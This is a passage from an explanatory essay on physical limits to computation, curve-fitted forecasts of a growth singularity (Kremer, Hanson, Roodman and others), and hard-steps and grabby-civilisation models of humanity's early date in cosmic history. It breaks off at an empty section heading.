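He also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, 10¹⁴ times Kurzweil's estimate for all human brains combined. But if each operation erased one bit at room temperature, it would give off heat at more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight striking the Earth. Heat therefore becomes a problem for any machine made of ordinary matter long before it reaches the quantum speed limit.

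The accelerating expansion of the universe also limits computing, because it is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman imagined a civilisation that sends out self-copying machines at nearly the speed of light, which turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. The civilisation could collect at most 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, because much of the matter is out of reach and the expansion weakens the beams on their way back.

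The accelerating expansion also produces a faint background radiation that keeps everything above about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. If the civilisation uses the Landauer minimum energy for each bit at that temperature, it could process 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits in its entire future. Reaching that total from a single bit takes 399 doublings, or just under 600 years at one doubling every 18 months, as in a common version of Moore's law. If we start instead from the number of operations one H100 performs in 18 months, and count each as one bit, about 485 years remain.

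Computing therefore cannot keep doubling forever, and the doubling would end within centuries even if most of the reachable universe were used as fuel. (People later used similar arithmetic about economic growth to argue that the present is an unusual time.) But a singularity forecast for 2045 requires only a few dozen doublings.

### How much room is left

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research group Forethought, tries to estimate how much AI as a whole can improve before reaching those limits. It measures progress in factors of ten of effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it.

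| Source of growth | Factors of ten left |
|---|---|
| Chips of the present kind | about 2 |
| All chips, up to the Landauer limit | about 6 |
| More chips, powered from the Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, powered by all the Sun's output | about 14 |
| Better software | about 12 |

The second row includes the first, and the fourth includes the third. For the Landauer limit, Forethought assumes that each 8-bit operation erases ten bits. The five factors of ten on Earth come from raising AI's share of world electricity a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3 per cent, and increasing the energy supply 3,000-fold with solar power. Chips, production on Earth and software together give 23 factors of ten, and using all the Sun's energy brings the total to 32.

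The software estimate is the weakest. Forethought assumed that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and guessed in March 2025 that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. It treated the difference as five factors of ten that better software could recover, then added four to ten more because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution did not design the brain for efficient learning. But the 10²⁴ figure depends on the brain's computing power. If the brain performs 10²¹ operations a second, the top of Carlsmith's main range, a lifetime of learning takes about 10³⁰ operations, and the first five factors of ten disappear.

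The limits on Earth are closer. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in 2024 and written by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, examined what could stop the largest training runs from growing fourfold a year. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times the computation it attributed to GPT-4.

| Constraint | Largest run possible in 2030 (operations) |
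|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites in the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays as signals pass through the system | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power and chips are the tightest constraints, and a shortage of chips would also limit how many experiments AI researchers could run. The range for data is wide because nobody knows how much images, video and AI-written text can add. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

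Fourfold growth can't continue for long after 2030. Efficiency improves only about 1.3-fold a year, so most of the growth must come from roughly tripling the power or from longer runs. If AI's total electricity use tripled every year, it would rise a hundredfold in about four years and reach the share that Forethought treats as the maximum. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency expected much slower growth. It projected that all data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024, or just under 3 per cent of world electricity. The largest training runs can grow faster than the total only while they take an increasing share of it.

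### Does the ceiling come at human level?

Some sceptics think that progress will stop close to the current human level. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that universe-scale limits would come too late to matter. Its author expects the relevant limits to take hold when AI reaches our own level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude", because Moore's law is slowing down. But a slower trend only delays when machines reach a given level, without lowering the level they can eventually reach.

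The human brain is good evidence that physical law sets no limit there, since it runs on about 20 watts. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second is right, the brain performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. That is about 35 times better than the H100 but only a sixth of what Ho and colleagues expect from the best chips of the present kind. Those chips would need three or four watts to match the brain. With Carlsmith's high figure of 10²¹, they would need about 3.5 megawatts, as much as a large wind turbine produces. The brain can't perform many more than 10²¹ operations a second unless they are reversible, because the Landauer limit means that 20 watts can erase only about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at body temperature.

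A machine can also be much larger than a brain. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Filled with H100s, which already exist, it would match the computation of about 1.4 million brains on Carlsmith's lower figure, ignoring the power needed for cooling. Physics won't stop progress near the human level, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone can write the software, as the supercomputers of 2010 showed.

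Ord lists several limits that could stop progress before it reaches the physical ones. The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm, and training data may lack knowledge that people never write down. He adds that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.

### From hyperbola to S-curve

The effect of a ceiling on the date of a singularity depends on its height. The logistic equation adds a brake to exponential growth, and the same brake works on a hyperbola:

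dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/K)

The curve follows the hyperbola while A is far below the ceiling K, rises fastest at two thirds of K, and then levels off. Starting from A = 1, the solution gives the time at which A reaches any level below K:

t = (1/k) [1 − 1/A + (1/K) ln(A(K − 1)/(K − A))]

With k = 0.01 and no ceiling, A follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite in year 100. The table gives the year A reaches certain levels under different ceilings.

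| Ceiling K | A reaches 5 | A reaches half of K | A reaches 99% of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102.0 | 102.0 | 157.8 |
| 1,000 | 80.2 | 100.5 | 101.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| None | 80.0 | – | – |

In the first row, the ceiling changes the whole forecast. Growth is gentle throughout, A takes more than half a century to complete the second half of its rise, and nothing special happens in year 100. In the third row, A climbs from 1,000 to nearly a million in about five weeks around year 100. A no longer becomes infinite, but a prediction of an enormous jump that year, based on the hyperbola, would have been right.

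The physical limits on computation are far above the first row. They don't determine how far ability can grow, since it might rise much more slowly than computation or stop at one of Ord's earlier limits.

The five-week jump also depends on improvements following one another ever faster. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can shrink towards zero, because some steps, such as training a model or developing a new way to make chips, take a minimum amount of time. If each round still improved ability by a fixed proportion, growth would become a fast exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, then level off later as ability neared the ceiling.

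## 2000 to 2021: curves fitted to the whole of human history

The physical limits on computation leave room for a long acceleration, but we can't infer from them whether growth will accelerate. Several researchers have tried to answer that question by fitting curves to historical data. The population curve of 1960 covered two thousand years, while the later fits go back ten thousand years, a million years, or to the Big Bang. Many of the later fits also use gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because output kept growing strongly after birth rates fell.

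### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation of why growth sped up. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. Every farmer can use the same plough design, for example, and inventing it takes the same effort however many people use it. A larger population contains more potential inventors, so its technology should improve faster.

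Let Y be output, N population and A the level of technology. The amount of land doesn't change, so each extra worker adds less than the one before:

Y = A N^α, with α below 1

Kremer adds an assumption from Thomas Malthus. Whenever income per person rises above a subsistence level y, population grows until crowding brings income back down to y. Income per person is A N^(α−1), so population settles at:

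N = (A/y)^(1/(1−α))

He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and that an invention raises technology by a given proportion. Technology then grows at the rate gN, where g is research productivity per person. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, and so:

dN/dt = [g/(1−α)] N²

This is hyperbolic growth, with the same exponent of 2 as the 1960 fit. If the equation is right, the growth rate divided by the population should be the same in every period.

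| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth rate per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

The last column varies by a factor of about three, while population grows more than a thousandfold. Using 37 dates since one million BC, Kremer found that each additional billion people was associated with an extra 0.524 percentage points of annual growth. He did not extrapolate this relationship, but starting from the 1960 population of 3.02 billion, it implies that population would become infinite after 1/(0.00524 × 3.02), or 63 years, in 2023.

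Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. By 1500, the regions with more land, and so probably larger early populations, had more advanced technology, with the Old World first and Tasmania last. This comparison doesn't depend on estimates of the ancient world population, but it covers only a few regions, which also differed in crops, animals and climate.

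The same paper explains why population stopped following the hyperbola. Population can grow only so fast, so technology eventually improves faster than population can respond, and income per person rises. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, so in this fuller version of the model, population growth peaks and then declines. Technology may keep accelerating or settle into a steady rate of growth, depending on how much harder new ideas become to find.

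### A few jumps instead of one curve

Hanson, the economist who had objected to Yudkowsky's series, thought that history might consist of a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. He tested this on world output since two million BC in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998). In the paper's May 2000 version, his preferred model has three periods, which he calls modes.

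| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of output |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

If x is the output of an older mode and y that of a newer one, the model combines them as:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The switch is sudden when a is large and gradual when a is near zero. Hanson's fit gave a value of 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, because the two competed for the same land. It gave 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which supplied farmers with better tools and took on the workers they no longer needed. The average error was 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But a closer fit was to be expected, because Hanson's model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three.

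Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed up growth about as much as earlier ones had. Farming output doubled 246 times as fast as hunting output, and industrial output 144 times as fast as farming output. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date is much less certain. If each mode multiplies output by about as much as an earlier one did, the next should have begun in 1976 or 1996, or will begin in 2072. Another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he later summed up the forecast as a change, within a century or so, to an economy that doubles every month or faster.

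He checked his method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. A simpler version of the model, a sum of four exponentials, then predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century. Output actually grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, but it has overestimated growth since 2000. In that version, farming and industry contribute equally in 2020, and output grows at about 5.5 per cent a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7 per cent a year.

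### Critical points and milestones

In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001), the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette modelled population, world output and stock market indices each with a single accelerating curve, a power law that becomes infinite at a finite date. They found all of these compatible with the same date, 2052, give or take ten years.

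In a passage that Sandberg quotes, they write that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", as when a liquid boils. They did not expect anything to become infinite. Population growth had peaked in about 1970, some 80 years before the date they forecast, and they took this as a sign that the transition had begun. This reading makes the forecast hard to refute, because both faster growth and a slowdown would count as signs that the date is approaching.

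Other researchers worked with lists of turning points, such as the first cells, the first tools and the printing press. Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, listed about twenty, from the origin of life to the spread of computers. Each interval between turning points was about 2.7 times shorter than the one before. If this pattern continues, the intervals still to come add up to the last one divided by 1.7. After a final interval of 40 years, for example, infinitely many turning points would fit into the next 24 years. Panov calculated that the series would end in about 2004.

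Modis had merged 13 such lists into 28 milestones in *Forecasting the growth of complexity and change* (2002), and Kurzweil used the same lists as evidence of acceleration. The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev compared the two series in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). He plotted the number of milestones per year, R, and found that both series closely followed:

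R = C / (t₀ − t)

where C is a constant. The date t₀ was 2027 for Panov's list and 2029 for the one that Modis compiled and Kurzweil used. Korotayev thinks this date more likely marks the point at which development begins to slow than the start of an enormous acceleration. Modis fitted a logistic curve to his own milestones and concluded that the rate of change was already at its peak. In *Links between entropy, complexity, and the technological singularity* (2022), he wrote that the exponential trend would have produced five more milestones since his first study, but that none had occurred. His logistic curve puts the next two in about 2033 and 2078.

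The way people remember history could produce Korotayev's curve by itself. Suppose someone lists as many turning points between 1,000 and 100 years ago as between 10,000 and 1,000 years ago, because she knows more about recent times. The gaps between them are then roughly proportional to their distance from the present. The number of milestones per year follows Korotayev's equation, and t₀ falls close to the date of the list. So neither the good fit nor a t₀ near the present shows that evolution and history follow a common law.

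Counting papers has a similar problem. In February 2026 Cam Pedersen fitted curves to five measures of AI progress. Only the number of research papers about emergence (abilities that appear unexpectedly as models grow) followed a hyperbola, which he used to date the singularity to a particular day in July 2034. Paper counts measure how many researchers are interested in a subject. They can rise very fast while AI systems improve steadily, and they can't become infinite while the number of researchers is finite.

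### Roodman's random history

David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, produced the most careful of these fits. He described it in a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), and explained it for general readers in an essay, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

Roodman wanted a model that allowed for chance. If growth depends on the size of the economy, a plague that destroys a tenth of output also slows growth afterwards, and an early invention can bring later ones forward by centuries. Previous researchers had fitted a smooth curve and treated each point's distance from it as an error, which leaves out these lasting effects. The problem is worse when the observations are unevenly spaced, as in his main series, where the first two are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. He also hoped that randomness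 would make infinite output a possibility instead of a certainty.

His equation for output Y is:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term describes output that people reinvest to produce more, where s is the rate of investment. B, the scale effect, measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. The second term covers gains or losses at a constant rate, such as the decay of buildings and skills. In the last term, dW is a random push at every instant, and σ sets its strength.

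Substituting X = Y^(−B) makes the equation easier to follow. As output grows, X shrinks, and output becomes infinite when X reaches zero. Without decay or randomness, X falls in a straight line at the rate Bs. Randomness makes X fluctuate as it falls, so it can reach zero earlier or later.

Roodman's preferred series starts in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, a total of $1.6 billion in 1990 prices. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. The best fit for B was 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so the growth rate rises by 46 per cent whenever output doubles. When the equation is run from the 2019 level of output, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047. Even with randomness included, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

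The 95 per cent range for the median is 16 years either way. It allows for uncertainty in the equation's parameters, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Adding three older estimates, back to one million BC, moves the median to 2041. Also using yearly figures since 1950, instead of one per decade, moves it to 2060.

Simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC vary widely. In one of the twenty that Roodman plots, growth takes off before 3000 BC, and in others it still has not taken off by AD 5000. The real record stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such simulations. A harder test is to fit the model only to earlier data and predict the next observation. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions made from data up to 1700. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were all low.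 If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. Roodman concluded that the nineteenth century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record suggests.

Recent slow growth has little effect on his date. In his equation, the next change in output depends only on its present level, so a few slow decades count as bad luck and growth should return to its old path. On a hyperbola, the time left until infinity is:

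1 / (B × growth rate)

With B at 0.55, a date of 2047, 28 years after 2019, requires growth of about 6.5 per cent a year. The actual rate for 2000 to 2019, 3.7 per cent, gives about 50 years, or 2069. On a hyperbola ending in 2047, output would rise by 68 per cent between 2019 and 2026, but at the actual pace of about 3 per cent a year it has risen by little more than 20 per cent.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either, because real inventions take time to spread, and that delay is enough to prevent it. But he argues that economists have no equally natural explanation for steady growth. Robert Solow, who developed the standard model in the 1950s, assumed that technology improves at a constant rate. Roodman shows that growth accelerates when people can invest in technology as they invest in factories. Suppose that an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology,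 and produces one unit of output. In one generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation raises each input from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold, to 36.

He also simulated an economy that uses up natural resources as it grows, and its output shot up and then collapsed. He takes all this as evidence that the economy's long-run path is unstable and could lead to an explosion or a collapse, and he thinks AI is the most plausible cause of an explosion.

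### How good is the record?

The researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned the whole approach in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that most figures for the distant past are too unreliable to show how growth changed from one millennium to the next. He also argued that the farming and industrial revolutions may have been separate events, each with its own causes, rather than stages in one continuous acceleration.

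He has good reason to worry about the data. Nobody measured world output before modern times. Hanson took his figures from DeLong (1998), who combined population estimates with modern figures for income. DeLong estimated earlier incomes from a relation between income and population growth that, according to Hanson (2000), held from roughly 1850 to 1950. One of Hanson's earliest data points is a population of half a million around 750,000 BC. Roodman checked the source and found that its own assumptions about area and density give 9.65 million, and its author readily accepted that there was probably an error. In a historical database that Roodman used, the stated uncertainty of population figures is 75 per cent for AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC.

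Random errors can't easily create the pattern Kremer found, however. If an estimate is too low, the growth after it looks too fast, so errors tend to make small populations appear to grow quickly, the opposite of his result. The date when Roodman's model reaches infinity also hardly depends on the ancient figures. When he raised or lowered all his estimates in proportion to their uncertainty, the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050.

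Garfinkel's point about separate transitions is harder to answer. Roodman's own test supports it, because the surprising results for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are consecutive. If growth is steady between transitions, the curve contains no information about when the next one will come, so a forecaster would need to know what causes a transition and whether that cause is now present.

Another objection is that the shift to smaller families, known as the demographic transition, broke the link between output and the number of inventors. This explains why the acceleration stopped, even if the older data are right. It also fits the record of the richest countries. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, with no lasting acceleration.

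Recent productivity may not even be growing exponentially. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, rises by constant amounts instead of constant percentages. This means an exponent of 0 in the growth equation. Additive growth is still compatible with past acceleration. Kremer showed that if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, and land accounts for a third of output, the growth rate of population is still proportional to N^(2/3), because more people make more inventions. But if the number of inventors doesn't grow, percentage growth keeps slowing.

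### Could machines restart the acceleration?

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in current statistics instead of the distant past. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he argued that the answer depends on how easily capital, especially computers and software, can replace labour. A common equation for output from capital K and labour L is:

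Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily machines (K) and workers (L) can replace each other. If L stays at 1 while K rises from 1 to 10,000, output grows about 2,550-fold with an elasticity of 2, but less than doubles with an elasticity of ½, because the shortage of workers limits it. When the elasticity is above 1, people can reinvest output in machines without reaching that limit, and if the machines also keep improving, growth speeds up.

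If computers were pushing the economy toward a singularity, capital's share of income should be rising, computers and software should make up an increasing share of capital, and productivity, wages and investment should all be growing faster and faster. Nordhaus found the first two trends, but at a pace that left the singularity about a century away. Most of his other tests were negative, and he concluded that it was not near. His data, which end before the recent advances in language models, show that computers had not yet set off an acceleration, but they don't rule out that more capable AI will.

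In a second report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asks whether explosive growth could happen by 2100. He defines it as growth of more than 30 per cent a year, a rate at which output doubles every 2.6 years. The question mattered to Open Philanthropy because a colleague's forecast defined transformative AI as AI that raises world growth to 20 or 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate.

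He explains history much as Kremer does, and growth in the leading economies becomes steady after the demographic transition. As in Alexander's essay, AI that could do nearly all human work would restart the acceleration by letting people turn output into more labour again.

An equation in Sandberg's review shows how this could happen with a constant human population. Suppose that research uses capital K as well as people, and that technology A improves according to:

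dA/dt = c K^β A^θ

If capital grows in step with technology, K is proportional to A, and the right-hand side becomes proportional to A^(β+θ). Technology then becomes infinite at a finite date whenever β + θ is above 1. The more of the research that machines can do, the larger β is. (Later work applies equations of this kind to AI research itself.)

Davidson concluded that economics gives no good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century. The conclusion depends on how complete automation is. If some essential work still needs people, that work limits growth, as in the example with an elasticity of ½.

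Demand may be another obstacle. When a product becomes cheaper, people may buy more of it but still spend a smaller share of their income on it, as with food. Nordhaus tested whether the share spent on information goods rises as they become cheaper, and the evidence did not support this. In October 2026 the economist John Quiggin also argued from demand. Suppose households spend a tenth of their income on things AI can make, and the price of these things falls by 99 per cent. Households can then buy everything they bought before for about 90 per cent of the cost. This large gain happens only once, because further price cuts save almost nothing. Growth then depends on things like housing and care, which AI has not made cheaper.

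This argument works well against AI that transforms only a few industries. It is weaker against Davidson's scenario, in which machines can also build houses and look after people, since few expensive products would be left to slow growth. People might still insist on human teachers or nurses, and the supply of land doesn't grow. How much human services and land would limit growth depends on how much of their income people spend on them.

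### The dates side by side

| Fit | Data | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer, regression extended from 1960 | World population since 1 million BC | 2023 |
| Hanson, hyperbola | World output since 2 million BC | 2004 |
| Hanson, growth modes | The same | No infinity; next mode most likely within a century |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population, output and stock markets | 2052 ± 10 |
| Panov | Turning points since the origin of life | About 2004 |
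| Korotayev | Panov's list | 2027 |
| Korotayev | The list of Modis and Kurzweil | 2029 |
| Modis, logistic curve | His own list | No infinity; change fastest around now |
| Roodman | World output since 10,000 BC | 2047 (2041 and 2060 with other samples) |
| Pedersen | Papers on emergence | July 2034 |

Three of these dates have already passed. The others fall between the late 2020s and about 2060, and much of their apparent agreement follows from the shape of the curve. With a scale effect between 0.5 and 1 and present growth of 2 to 5 per cent a year, the formula for the time left gives between 20 and 100 years. Almost any hyperbola that passes through recent economic data will therefore become infinite within about a century, regardless of how fast the economy grew in the Stone Age.

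The predicted date of the singularity depends on which period the researcher uses. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* puts it between 1700 and 2000 based on growth from about AD 1 to 500, at about 2100 based on growth from 500 to 1000, and in the late twentieth century based on growth from 1300 to 1950. The date also moves later if growth stays constant. At 3 per cent a year, the formula with Roodman's scale effect always gives a date about 60 years away. The remaining time shrinks only if growth speeds up, and growth in world output has shown no lasting acceleration since the 1960s.

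## From 1983: are we early in the history of the universe?

Panov's list of turning points runs from the origin of life on Earth to the spread of computers, about four billion years later. Astronomers have asked whether that sequence came early in the history of the universe. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and a star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years. The smallest stars, with about a twelfth of the Sun's mass, burn their fuel so slowly that they last about ten trillion years. If their planets can support life, only about 0.14 per cent of the time available for life has passed.

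### Life around small stars

Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016), in *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, calculated when life is most likely to exist. They combined the rate at which stars form, the number of stars of each mass and how long each star lasts, and assumed that a suitable planet is equally likely to bear life around any star. If life needs a star much like the Sun, the most likely time is now. If stars down to a quarter of the Sun's mass can also support life, the peak comes about a hundred times later. If the smallest stars are included, the peak comes in about ten trillion years.

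The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, has only 0.12 times the Sun's mass. Loeb and colleagues write that if astronomers found life there, the probability of our existing this early would be about 0.1 per cent.

But small stars may be bad places for life. When young, they give off flares and ultraviolet radiation that could strip a planet of its atmosphere. A planet also has to orbit close to such a star to keep its water liquid, and at that distance it tends to become tidally locked, with one side always facing the star. Astronomers may settle this by looking for oxygen and methane together in the atmospheres of these planets. Until then, anyone sure that our date is typical has to conclude that small stars are hostile to life, which is a large claim to base on the date alone.

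### Carter's hard steps

Loeb and colleagues did not include the time that evolution takes. Carter's 1983 model includes it, and starts from a coincidence that *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* describes. Intelligent life took about four billion years to emerge on Earth, and in about one billion more the brightening Sun will make the planet unfit for complex life. Evolution and the burning of stars are different processes, so the time evolution typically needs could have been a thousand times shorter or longer than a star's life. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared early in Earth's history. If it is much longer, most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves, and observers live only on the rare planets where it evolved in time.

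Suppose that evolution must complete n hard steps in order, and that step i takes aᵢ years on average, far longer than the T years for which the planet is habitable. The chance of completing one step by time t is about t/a₁. For two steps, we add up the chances that the first comes at each moment before t and the second follows in the time left, which gives t²/(2a₁a₂). In general:

P(all n steps by time t) ≈ tⁿ / (n! a₁a₂…aₙ)

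Among the planets that succeed within T years, the share that have finished by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. Their average finishing time is therefore nT/(n + 1), and the average time left afterwards is:

T/(n + 1)

The values of aᵢ have cancelled out. On the planets that succeed, each hard step also takes T/(n + 1) years on average, whether its usual wait is a hundred billion years or a hundred trillion.

Medical researchers have used the same mathematics for cancer since 1953. A cell becomes cancerous only after several mutations. Each mutation would usually take far longer than a lifetime to occur in any given cell, but a body has about 30 trillion cells. The risk of cancer rises as a power of age, as the model predicts.

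Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use the formula in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* to estimate the number of hard steps on Earth. They take T to be 5.4 billion years and the time left to be 1.1 billion, which makes n about 3.9. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and if that was a hard step of average length, n is about 12.5. They choose 6 as a middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible. When Carter expected Earth to remain habitable for another five billion years, he thought there were only one or two hard steps. The shorter estimate of the time left led him to raise that number, as the title of Carter (2007), *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, indicates.

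The time left on one planet is weak evidence about n, the number of hard steps. With one hard step, a fifth of successful planets would have as little habitable time left as Earth does, or less. With ten, a tenth would have as much time left as Earth does, or more.

### Why hard steps make our date stranger

The chance that a planet produces intelligence rises as Tⁿ, so a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years instead of 5 billion is 10ⁿ times as likely to do so, or a million times if n = 6. Even if only one planet in 10,000 stayed habitable that long, about 99 per cent of civilisations would arise on those planets, and half of those civilisations would take more than 44 billion years to appear.

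Hanson and colleagues combined this power law with the history of star formation. With six hard steps, fewer than 10.6 per cent of all civilisations that ever appear would have done so by today, even if no planet is habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets stay habitable for over a trillion years, the figure is below 1 per cent. Our date is typical only if there are very few hard steps and almost no small stars can host civilisations. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) notes that, if the hard-steps model is right, we are also unlikely to orbit a yellow star unless tidally locked planets are uninhabitable.

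Hanson and colleagues doubt that small stars are so hostile. Most of the proposed dangers matter little on a planet covered by ocean, and such planets seem to be common. Ruling out small stars altogether assumes that advanced life can arise only by a path close to the one it took on Earth.

### Were the steps hard?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tested Carter's idea against the dates of several transitions, including the origin of life, the first complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. Using a Bayesian model with priors meant to favour no particular speed of evolution, they found that the expected transition times probably exceed the lifetime of Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. This result depends a good deal on the priors. Observers always live on a planet where the transitions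 happened in time, so the dates can't rule out even extremely slow transitions, which keep most of the probability the priors gave them.

In 2021 Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps had occurred. Daniel Mills and his co-authors have since criticized it in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2025. Drawing on geobiology, the study of how life and Earth's surface changed together, they argue that a transition that seems to have happened only once need not have been improbable. The first organisms to manage it may have taken over the niche and shut out later ones, or other lineages may have managed it and died out without a trace. The long wait could also have occurred because the environment had to change first. Large animals, for example, need oxygen,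 which took billions of years to build up in the atmosphere. On this account the evolution of something like humans was more predictable than Carter thought, though the paper doesn't claim that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

If Mills and colleagues are right, longer-lived planets lose their enormous advantage. Intelligence would appear once conditions allowed, perhaps four billion years after a planet formed, and a further 50 billion years would add little to the chance of it appearing. Our early arrival would then be much less surprising, but it would be more surprising that we see no other civilisations, because many planets are billions of years older than Earth and should have produced them long ago.

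### A deadline for latecomers

Hanson and colleagues keep the hard steps but propose that some civilisations, which they call "grabby", stop others from arising late. Grabby civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Once they have filled space, no new civilisation can arise independently on any planet, however long its star lasts. Nearly all the late civilisations that made us look early would therefore never exist.

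In the model, which has three parameters, the chance that an expanding civilisation has begun in a given region by time t is (t/k)ⁿ, unless another has already reached the region. To simulate this, the researchers place possible starting points at random in space, draw their dates from this power law and delete any that fall inside an earlier civilisation's territory.

| Parameter | Evidence | Estimate |
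|---|---|---|
| Power, n | Timing of events in Earth's history | 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| Timescale, k | Our own date, treated as a typical starting date | Within about a factor of two |
| Speed of expansion, s | We see no expanding civilisations | More than half the speed of light |

The second estimate assumes that humanity has some chance of founding an expanding civilisation within about ten million years. It also assumes that this chance makes our date a fair sample of when such civilisations begin, even if our descendants never expand.

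The third estimate comes from a selection effect. If a civilisation started a billion light years away and expanded at a tenth of the speed of light, we could see it for nine billion years before it arrived, ignoring the expansion of the universe. At nine tenths, we would have only about 110 million years. The model implies that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, so if they were slow, we should see some, whereas if they are fast, almost everyone who could see them has already been overrun. Hanson and colleagues also consider civilisations whose territory looks only slightly different from the rest of space. These could expand more slowly, and astronomers might find their borders as faint circles in the sky.

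The deadline makes our date fairly ordinary. With n = 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, a quarter of expanding civilisations begin within 15.25 billion years of the Big Bang and three quarters within 21.24 billion, which puts us in the earliest quarter. This doesn't independently support the model, because the researchers set the timescale by assuming that our rank was random among civilisations that see no others. The model does show that such a rank is possible even if planets stay habitable for trillions of years.

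If our descendants expand, they should meet another civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Quiet civilisations must be rare too, unless very few of them ever start expanding. We can expect at least one other civilisation to have existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every expanding one. To expect one that is active now, we would need a ratio above ten million to one, even if each quiet civilisation lasts a million years. Anyone who hopes to detect neighbours by radio therefore has to accept that civilisations like ours almost never expand through space.

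### What the model leaves out

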